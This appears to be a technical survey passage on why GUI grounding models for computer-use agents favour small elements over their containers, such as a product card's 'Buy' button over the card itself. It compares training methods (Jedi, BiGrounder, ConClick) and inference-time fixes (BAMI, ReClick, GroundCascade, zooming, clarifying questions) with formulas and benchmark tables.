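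The wording of the pairs has to vary, or the model will learn a new shortcut from them. If every container instruction includes "whole card", the model can learn to pick something large when it sees those words and still pick a small element when asked for "the notification at the top". The examples also need bounding boxes, because a point at the card's centre also falls on the picture inside it and so doesn't show which of the two is the target.

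Real pages that record which elements contain which are the obvious source of training data on containers, but they are scarce, so *GUI-Primitives* used a program to draw its containment items. Another option is to infer containers from boxes that have no recorded hierarchy. The compact groups of elements in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* closely match real interface trees.

A developer could draw a rectangle around each group and treat it as a container, although the rectangle would miss the padding. For the kettle's card, a rectangle around the picture, title and button measures 260 by 360 pixels and has an IoU of 0.78 with the card. Such rectangles would be accurate enough to teach the model which level to choose, but not to draw precise outlines. Someone would also have to name the groups and discard those that mean nothing to users.

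More data alone may not be enough. *GUI-Perturbed* attributes the failure of its fine-tuning partly to the method, which trained very few parameters.

### Jedi's data for icons, components and layouts

Jedi is the largest attempt to build separate data for different kinds of element. Its icons come from code repositories, websites and the files of installed programs. Its components, such as sliders and tables, come from web pages that language models generated with standard interface libraries. For layouts, Xie, Deng and colleagues exported designs from Figma, a design tool that records the hierarchy of elements along with their boxes. They also used screenshots of real desktops, but these have no hierarchy because their boxes came from OmniParser.

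The mix of examples depends more on which components the libraries offer than on which ones users need. Three of the four component libraries have a plain "card" component, and pages built around it supplied about 14,000 of 1.2 million component examples, compared with about 112,000 from pages built around tabs. Even on the card pages, the target may be a button inside the card.

Xie, Deng and colleagues tested how the amount of each type of training data affects accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the icon, component or layout data, and on all three together, with the same number of training steps each time. Accuracy generally rose with more data and showed no sign of levelling off. It rose more steadily with the mixture than with a single type, where it fluctuated.

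The experiment supports mixing data types, but it doesn't test a correction for the bias toward small elements. It varied the amount of layout data, which includes many small elements inside larger ones, and measured overall accuracy by whether predictions fell inside the target's box. It also didn't remove one type from the full mixture to measure the effect on accuracy.

*Ferret-UI Lite* (2025), which trains small models to run on devices, removed whole datasets from the training mixture. Leaving out Jedi lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 47.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 90.5% to 88.4% on ScreenSpot-v2, where the drop was the largest for any of the five datasets. Jedi was therefore useful to the mixture, but these results don't show which of its element types helped.

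The scores by category on OSWorld-G give a rough idea of where the full Jedi training helped most.

| Category | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jedi-7B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 45.6% | 65.9% | 20.3 |
| Element recognition | 32.7% | 55.5% | 22.8 |
| Layout understanding | 41.9% | 57.7% | 15.8 |
| Fine-grained manipulation | 18.1% | 46.9% | 28.8 |

Layout understanding gained least, even though Jedi has a portion dedicated to layout. Fine-grained manipulation, which often involves very small targets, gained most. The same two categories gained least and most in the 3B model. However, layout understanding started with a higher score than every category except text. The training mix also included older datasets and over a million in-house examples, so Jedi's own data may not explain the pattern.

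### Describing elements as well as finding them

A model could also learn the difference between a card and its button by describing them. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models both to find the location for an instruction and to write an instruction for a location. They doubled the supervised data from 2.24 million to 4.48 million examples by adding a reversed copy of each grounding example, and trained for two passes over the combined set.

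The reinforcement learning stage trains the model both to write instructions for targets and to find targets from instructions. The model writes four instructions for each target, and BERTScore measures how similar each one is to the original. If an instruction is similar enough, the model tries four times to find the target from it; otherwise, it uses the original. A new instruction earns a reward only if it is similar enough to the original and at least one of the four attempts succeeds. The attempts earn separate rewards.

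| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G, refined | UI-Vision | MMBench-GUI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 93.5% | 65.3% | 26.9% | 81.2% | 65.2% |
| Supervised, one direction | 59.4% | 90.6% | 65.2% | 39.7% | 79.8% | 66.9% |
| Supervised, both directions | 60.2% | 91.2% | 65.7% | 39.9% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning on finding only | 63.7% | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.1% | 85.3% | 70.9% |
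| Then reinforcement learning in both directions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 69.5% | 46.6% | 87.5% | 72.8% |

The reverse direction added 0.7 points in supervised training and another 1.9 in reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining gain came from ordinary training. About half of the total gain came from UI-Vision alone.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the model had become less sensitive to wording by giving it four equivalent instructions for each element in OSWorld-G. Before training, the model found 56.0% of elements with all four instructions and 73.4% with at least one. After training, it found 60.5% and 75.3%, so the gap narrowed from 17.4 to 14.8 points. The improvement is small, and the rewordings never changed the target from a container to a child.

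Whether this approach would help with containers depends on whether the location is given as a point or a box. A point at the card's centre is not enough to determine whether the model should describe the card or the picture, but a box is. About a third of BiGrounder's supervised examples use boxes.

For those examples, the reward is also well suited to nested elements. It is

0.8 e^−*E* + 0.2 IoU,

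where *E* grows very quickly once the box's centre or size is more than about six pixels off. If the target is the kettle's card, a box around the picture earns about 0.10 and a box around the "Buy" button earns 0.01. The reward treats the opposite mistake in the same way, so the model does best by choosing the likelier element.

Two features of the training data make the bias harder to remove. Most of the data comes from ScaleCUA, whose developers prioritized the innermost elements on phone screens. Shi and colleagues also filtered the data by pass rate before reinforcement learning, keeping only examples on which the model succeeded in one to three of four attempts. This filter tends to remove large targets.

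### How ConClick contrasts a target with a distractor

Ordinary supervised training shows the model the right answer and never identifies a tempting wrong one. *ConClick* adds that information. For the supervised data, Zhang and colleagues looked for mistakes that two models shared:

1. GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B each attempted examples from Click-100k.
2. If both clicked the same wrong element, according to OmniParser's boxes, that element became the distractor.
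3. Gemini 3.5 Flash checked that the target fitted the instruction and the distractor didn't. Examples in which both would do were dropped.

This left 4,292 target-distractor pairs. Zhang and colleagues added the same number of ordinary examples, spread evenly over the 86 parts of Click-100k, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on all 8,584.

The training compares how much attention the model pays to the two elements. A vision-language model divides the screenshot into small patches and represents each as a visual token. Its attention scores measure how strongly the end of the prompt draws on each token. ConClick takes these scores from six layers of the model, combines them with learned weights, and obtains one score *s*ᵢ for each token. The score of a region with *N* tokens is

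*S* = ln[(e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ) / *N*],

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the region. It is the logarithm of an average, so a region doesn't score higher merely because it is large.

Two losses then push the target's score, *S*⁺, above the others. The listwise loss is

*L*list = −ln(e^*S*⁺ / sum of e^*S* over all candidates).

The candidates are the target, the known distractor and up to three other regions that currently score highest. The pairwise loss compares the target only with the known distractor, whose score is *S*⁻:

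*L*pair = ln(1 + e^(0.3 + *S*⁻ − *S*⁺)).

The 0.3 is a margin, which keeps the loss substantial until the target's score is clearly higher. In the invoice example, the user wants "Review details", but suppose the model scores it 1.0 and scores "Pay now" 1.5. The pairwise loss is then 1.17. If training raises the "Review details" score to 3.0 and lowers the "Pay now" score to 1.0, the loss falls to 0.17.

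The full loss for a pair is the usual coordinate loss plus 0.1 × (*L*list + 0.5 *L*pair), and the 0.1 weight drops to 0.05 in a short final stage. Ordinary examples use only the coordinate loss. After training, the model returns clicks as usual and needs no boxes from OmniParser.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | MMBench-GUI | Average | Average share of clicks on a wrong element |
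|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.71% | 63.33% | 83.72% | 67.25% | 25.91% |
| 8,584 random examples, coordinates only | 59.90% | 67.65% | 84.47% | 70.67% | 24.29% |
| ConClick's data, coordinates only | 62.43% | 68.63% | 84.92% | 71.99% | 23.82% |
| With the listwise loss | 64.26% | 70.20% | 85.81% | 73.42% | 23.44% |
| With the pairwise loss | 64.20% | 69.41% | 85.92% | 73.18% | 23.57% |
| With both losses | 66.03% | 70.20% | 86.28% | 74.17% | 22.50% |

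Of the total 11.3-point gain on ScreenSpot-Pro, 5.2 points came from fine-tuning on any 8,584 examples, 2.5 from choosing better examples, and 3.6 from the two contrastive losses. On OSWorld-G, the losses added 1.6 points, or eight more correct answers. They helped less with other starting models, adding about one point on average to each of InternVL3.5-8B and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B.

The method also prevented fewer wrong choices than its accuracy gain suggests. On ScreenSpot-Pro, clicks on a wrong element fell from 33.8% to 30.3% of all predictions, while other misses, mainly clicks on the background, fell from 11.5% to 3.7%. More than two thirds of the gain therefore came from better aim or valid output rather than better choices between elements. On OSWorld-G, by contrast, the drop in wrong-element clicks accounted for three quarters of the gain.

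### Would ConClick help with containers?

Judging from its formulas and settings, ConClick would probably do little to reduce small-element bias in its present form. The method seems suited to the problem, since the card could be the target and the "Buy" button the distractor, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on nested elements.

ConClick's dataset would never include a pair with a card as the target and a button inside it as the distractor, because a click on the button counts as a correct click on the card. Adding the pair by hand wouldn't help. ConClick removes any tokens that the target and distractor share, and all of the button's tokens also belong to the card. The button would have no tokens left, so the example would use only the coordinate loss. The button couldn't be one of the three extra candidates either, because those exclude regions that overlap the target.

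Lifting these rules would expose a problem with the region score, which can be much lower for a container than for a small element inside it. Suppose a card covers 40 tokens, four of which belong to a button, and the exponentiated score e^*s* is 8 for each of the button's tokens and 1 for each of the other 36. The button's region score is ln 8 = 2.08. The card's average e^*s* is (4 × 8 + 36 × 1) / 40 = 1.7, so its region score is only ln 1.7 = 0.53, even though it contains all of the button's tokens.

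Whatever the numbers, the card can outscore all its child elements only if the bare space between them scores higher than any of them, because the card's score averages over both. For that to happen, the contrastive losses would have to train the model to attend to the card's background, which is possible but an odd way to represent "the whole card". Replacing the average with a sum would produce the opposite bias, because no child element could outscore its container. In this example, the card would score ln 68 = 4.22 and the button ln 32 = 3.47.

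A better adaptation, which nobody seems to have tried, might contrast complete answers instead of regions. With a model that returns boxes, the card's box could be the preferred answer and the button's box the rejected one for an instruction about the card, as in the DPO method that worked for Phi-Ground. The two would be swapped for the paired instruction about the button.

ConClick could still help when the distractor, such as the search icon at the top of the page, is outside the card. The card and the distractor don't overlap, so all the losses apply.

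### Side effects to measure

Any correction that gives containers more weight reduces the relative weight of small elements. In the running example, the child elements' share of the training signal falls from 80% to 40%. If the number of training steps stays the same, the model gets half as much training on buttons and titles and may locate them less accurately. A developer should therefore report accuracy by target size before and after the correction, on a benchmark with many small targets, such as ScreenSpot-Pro.

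Overcorrection is harder to recognise. Even if the weights work perfectly, a model that always returns its most probable answer will now choose the card for every ambiguous instruction. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but in every remaining error the model chooses the card when the person meant the button. The developer should compare the card's share of sampled answers with how often people mean the card to see whether the correction went too far. The developer should also count mistakes in both directions separately for clearly worded instructions, since a model that chooses the card after "Click the button in the card" has been overcorrected.

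General accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to containers. In BiGrounder's experiments, supervised training in one direction lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 93.5% to 90.6%, and only reinforcement learning restored it. ConClick improved its average on MMBench-GUI but did worse on web pages, where accuracy on the harder instructions fell from 80.2% to 77.6%. The fairest comparison is with a copy of the model trained on the same number of ordinary examples, as in ConClick's ablation. Without that comparison, the general effects of fine-tuning may be mistaken for effects of the correction.

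A corrected model is also worth testing on whole tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner, BiGrounder raised success on OSWorld from 40.2% to 42.8%. Xie and colleagues report a rise from 23% to 51% with Jedi in the conference version of their paper, and from 5% to 27% in an earlier version. Few of these tasks are likely to depend on choosing a container over its child elements, so an unchanged success rate would show that the correction did no general harm, but not that it worked.

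## Can the bias be corrected without retraining?

A developer who can't retrain a grounding model can still change how an agent uses it. One option is to crop the screenshot around the model's first answer, enlarge the crop and ask again. Another is to collect several candidate answers and choose among them. *BAMI* and *GroundCascade* do both, and so does ReClick, a procedure published alongside *ConClick*. All three raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro:

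| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BAMI* | 51.9% | 57.8% | 12% |
| ReClick | 66.0% | 72.4% | 19% |
| *GroundCascade* | 82.7% | 85.3% | 15% |

The rows start from different models, and the starting score for *GroundCascade* already includes one zoom. All three scores count box hits, so they don't measure whether a method would move a click from the "Buy" button to the card. How each method works is the best guide to that.

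### Masking, choosing and cropping

In *BAMI*, Zhang and colleagues correct an answer in five steps:

1. The grounding model draws a box around its first choice.
2. The program blanks out that box and asks again, so the model has to propose something else. This produces two or three candidates.
3. A second model, such as GPT-5, chooses the best candidate.
4. The program crops the screenshot around the chosen box and repeats the first three steps on the crop.
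5. The agent clicks the centre of the final box.

They blank out boxes because sampling more answers produced almost identical ones. Even when sampled answers vary, picking the right one is hard. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight clicks per instruction from four models. Counting an instruction as solved if any of the eight was correct raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single answer. Picking the most central click changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points, because the correct click often appeared only once or twice.

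*BAMI* gives its second model two copies of the screenshot, each with a numbered box marking one candidate. The model is prompted to describe both elements, compare them and then choose. The prompt includes the rules described earlier, which favour interactive elements and rank boxes that hold several elements last. It also includes rules to follow common interface patterns, such as buttons for actions and text fields for input, to prefer an element in its normal state to one already selected, and not to rely on matching keywords alone.

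The ablation used TianXi-Action-7B as the grounding model and GPT-5 as the second model.

| Version | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| Grounding model alone | 51.9% |
| Choosing among candidates, no cropping | 54.3% |
| Cropping, no candidates | 55.2% |
| Both, with a plain prompt | 55.7% |
| Both, with a prompt that asks for reasoning | 57.0% |
| Both, with reasoning and the rules | 57.8% |

The rules added 0.8 points, or about 13 instructions. Changing the second model made a bigger difference. The weakest one tested, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, reached 55.3% with the full method. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5's existing knowledge of interfaces. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, the method raised OS-Atlas-7B's score by one point and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's by only 0.1.

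For nested elements, the order of the candidates matters. If the first box fits the "Buy" button, blanking it out leaves most of the card visible, so the model can still propose the card. If the first box fits the card, blanking it out also removes the picture, title and button. The procedure could therefore in principle correct a preference for small elements, but not one for containers. However, when the model does propose the card, the rule about boxes with several elements counts against it. If the second model chose the card anyway, the agent would click the card's centre, which is on the picture.

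Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller chooser, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, that runs locally and reaches 56.2%. Its training labels can be wrong when the target is a container. A candidate counts as correct if its centre falls inside the target's box or its IoU with the target is at least 0.5, and when both candidates are correct, the first is labelled as the right choice. If the target is a card, the first candidate is a button inside it and the second is the card itself, both count as correct, so the chooser is trained to keep the button.

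### Comparing clicks from four views

ReClick needs no second model. *ConClick* first takes a click from the full screenshot. It then divides the screen into four overlapping crops, keeps the two that get the most attention from the model, and adds a third crop centred on the first click. The program enlarges all three crops, and the model clicks once in each. Together with the first click, this gives four candidates, each from a different view.

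Each candidate gets two scores. The first, cross-view likelihood, is the probability the model assigns to the candidate's coordinates in the other views that contain that point. The second, spatial agreement, is higher the closer the candidate is to the other candidates. The program standardises both scores, adds them and picks the candidate with the highest total.

With the model trained by *ConClick*, ReClick raised average accuracy by 2.96 points, from 74.17% to 77.13%. The gain was 6.33 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, 1.57 on OSWorld-G and 1.00 on MMBench-GUI. Clicks on wrong elements fell from 22.5% to 20.6% of all predictions. Removing the two crops chosen by attention erased the gain, leaving the average at 74.12%. Removing either score lowered the average by less than 0.6 points. Looking at other parts of the screen evidently mattered more than the exact rule for comparing clicks.

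That rule gives little protection against a bias that affects most views. Suppose the model clicks the same point on the "Buy" button in three views and the card's centre in the fourth. After standardisation, spatial agreement is +0.58 for each click on the button and −1.73 for the click on the card's centre. With four candidates, a standardised score can't exceed +1.73, so even the highest possible likelihood score would only bring the total for the card's centre to zero. The three clicks on the button would then each have a likelihood score of −0.58, so their totals would also be zero. The click on the card's centre can therefore at best tie, however likely the other views make it.

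### Errors that both views share

In *GroundCascade*, Phoulady and Phoulady use disagreement between views to decide when to seek a second opinion. A model clicks once on the full screenshot and once on a crop half as wide and half as tall, centred on the first click. If the two clicks differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, the program accepts the click from the crop.

Otherwise, a second model makes the same two attempts. If the two models' clicks on their crops are close, the program returns the one from the model whose two clicks agree better. If only the full-screen clicks agree, under a stricter limit, it returns one of those, because zooming may have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If neither pair agrees, the program makes a final attempt on a crop that contains all the earlier clicks.

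Disagreement is a useful sign that a click may be wrong. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the first model's click on the crop was wrong in 40.3% of the cases sent to the second model, compared with 9.8% of those accepted at once. These consultations added 1.52 points, while the same number on random instructions would have added 0.28 on average.

Agreement is less reassuring, because 117 of the 232 remaining errors had passed the first check, and in 113 of those both clicks were wrong. In 72 of the 117, the whole target was inside the crop, so the model had a close view of the right element and still chose something else.

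A stable small-element bias would produce this kind of error. If the model switched from the card's centre to the button after zooming, the click would move 80 pixels across and 160 down, far beyond the 1% limit, and the program would consult the second model. If the model clicked the button both times, the program would accept the click. A second model would help only if it didn't have the same bias, and models trained on similarly filtered data might well share it.

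### Why zooming may make the container case worse

To measure when zooming helps, Liu and colleagues cropped screenshots around the target's true position. Cropping improved accuracy most for targets that filled little of the screen, and generally reduced it for those that filled more than 2%. When cropping fixed an error, the target typically filled only 0.32% of the first crop that worked. When the target filled more than about 5% of the crop, accuracy was lower than on the full screenshot, probably because the crop had removed useful context.

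The kettle's card is past both limits before cropping. The table shows how much of the view each element fills when the crop is centred on it.

| Element | Full screenshot | Half the width and height | A third of the width and height |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy" button | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Title | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Picture | 2.8% | 11.0% | 24.8% |
| Card | 5.8% | 23.1% | Doesn't fit |

The same zoom therefore brings the button into the size range where models find targets most easily and takes the card further out of it. This is an inference about containers, because Liu and colleagues grouped targets by size and not by whether they contained other elements. They also used box-hit scoring, so any confusion between a card and its button would be in addition to the losses they measured.

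A crop can also cut off the edges that show where a container ends. If the model first clicks the "Buy" button, *GroundCascade*'s crop starts 270 pixels above the click, so it includes the whole button but leaves out the top 90 pixels of the card. A crop a third of the screen's height is 360 pixels tall, so it can't contain the whole 400-pixel card.

*Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* reports a simple zoom of this last kind, applied to a model that normally answers in one step. The effect depended heavily on the benchmark:

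| Benchmark | Targets filling at least 0.25% of the screen | Without zoom | With zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 2% | 53.2% | 62.3% |
| OSWorld-G, refined wording | 26% | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| MMBench-GUI | 46% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 80% | 90.4% | 84.7% |

The benchmarks differ in more than target size, but the pattern fits the results from *ScaleDiag*. The paper's own method, ReLaViS, requires training, so it can't correct a finished model. Instead of cropping, it narrows the search inside the model, from the whole screen to groups of elements and then to the target. It too helped most with small targets. On UI-Vision, it beat the matched one-step model by 7.9 points on targets under 0.09% of the screen and by 0.1 points on those of at least 0.25%.

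Zooming out can undo some bad crops. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak et al.) enlarges the view again whenever the model's answer falls outside it, which raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy by an average of 2.2 points compared with only zooming in. But if the model clicks a "Buy" button instead of the container around it, the click is still inside the view, so it wouldn't trigger this step. Extending every crop to include the whole of the smallest container around the click would suit containers better, but no published study seems to have tried that.

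### Naming the level in the instruction

The planner in a computer-use agent often has information about what an element is needed for, so its instructions could specify whether the target is a small element or its container. "Select the whole card for the blue kettle" is less ambiguous than "Select the blue kettle". Researchers have tested more detailed instructions in general, but apparently not instructions that make this distinction.

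Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write several descriptions of each target and tested them on seven models and five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 57.6% with the original instructions to 65.4% when the description covered the target's appearance, and to 69.1% when it also gave the target's position relative to its neighbours. Adding the target's function and the user's goal raised it only to 69.9%. However, GPT-5.2 saw the correct element highlighted, which a planner would not.

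Adding a label such as "small" or "large" gave no consistent benefit. Under the thresholds in *ScaleDiag*, the kettle's card, picture and title would all be "large", so the label wouldn't distinguish the card from the picture and title inside it. A description such as "the second card in the top row, including its picture and price" is more promising. It also avoids mentioning the "Buy" button, which matters because models often click the element an instruction names.

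Kwak and colleagues found that rewriting instructions with GPT-4o added 5.2 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 9.6 on OSWorld-G. But a rewrite can be too specific, as in their example of the "Save" button. "The card with the grey border" could fail similarly if the border is too faint to see. Their rewriting model also receives only the zoomed crop, so it might describe the title or button because the rest of the card is missing. For nested elements, the planner should use the full screenshot to choose the level, and add only details that are visible there.

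### Offering the card and the button as marked candidates

A program could build the candidates from the element tree instead of relying on the model to propose both levels. It would start with the element under the first click, then add each container around it, moving up the tree. For a click on the "Buy" button, the candidates would be the button, the card, the product grid and the main panel. Each would appear in its own copy of the screenshot, as in *BAMI*, because nested outlines are hard to tell apart in one image.

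Numbered marks helped models in *GUI-Primitives*, but the candidates there didn't overlap, so models never had to choose between a container and its child. For that choice, the chooser's prompt should drop the rule against boxes with several elements and ask which element the user wants to act on. The program should also shuffle the candidates, in case the chooser tends to favour the first.

This approach needs a tree or a good substitute, since a card that OmniParser misses never becomes a candidate. An extra selection step can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. The final attempt in *GroundCascade* corrected 27 errors and introduced 9 on ScreenSpot-Pro, but on UI-Vision it corrected 70 and introduced 75. A developer should count both the corrections and the new errors on clearly worded instructions before adding this step.

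### Returning nested regions

A grounding model could also return several boxes, from the innermost element outwards, and let the agent pick the one that suits its action. For example, the agent would use the button's box to press "Buy" and the surrounding card's box to drag the product into a comparison list.

ReLaViS already produces something similar before it reaches its answer. Its training data narrow the search from about 74 elements on average to 28, then 10, then the target, and the intermediate groups often resemble containers. However, the model returns only a final click, and its training boxes are never nested, so it has no examples in which a card and its button are both possible targets. Returning the groups as well would be a modest change to the output, but it is untested, and the agent would still need a way to decide which group the user meant.

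### Asking the user when the actions differ

Some instructions don't contain enough information for any model to tell whether they refer to an element or its container. If the picture and the card both open the product's page, the agent can click either. But if clicking one selects the product and clicking the other buys it, it is safer for the agent to ask the user a short question than to guess.

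Kwak and colleagues suggest that agents ask for clarification, but they didn't test this. An agent that asked more readily would probably also interrupt more users whose requests were clear. Their system showed a similar trade-off when tested on impossible requests. One version recognised 68.5% of the impossible requests in OSWorld-G and wrongly refused 3.3% of the possible ones. A stricter version recognised 78.0% but wrongly refused 5.3%.

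An agent can decide when to ask the user by comparing the trouble a mistake would cause with the trouble of answering a question. If an unwanted purchase is as much trouble as answering 20 questions, the agent should ask once the chance of a wrong purchase exceeds 5%. But a model with a small-element bias underestimates that chance. After the filter in the running example, it would give the card a probability of 20% instead of 60%, and with no cards in its training data, the probability might be close to zero. The agent therefore shouldn't rely on the model's confidence alone. It should also ask whenever an ambiguous instruction could refer to nested elements with different effects and one of those effects is hard to undo.
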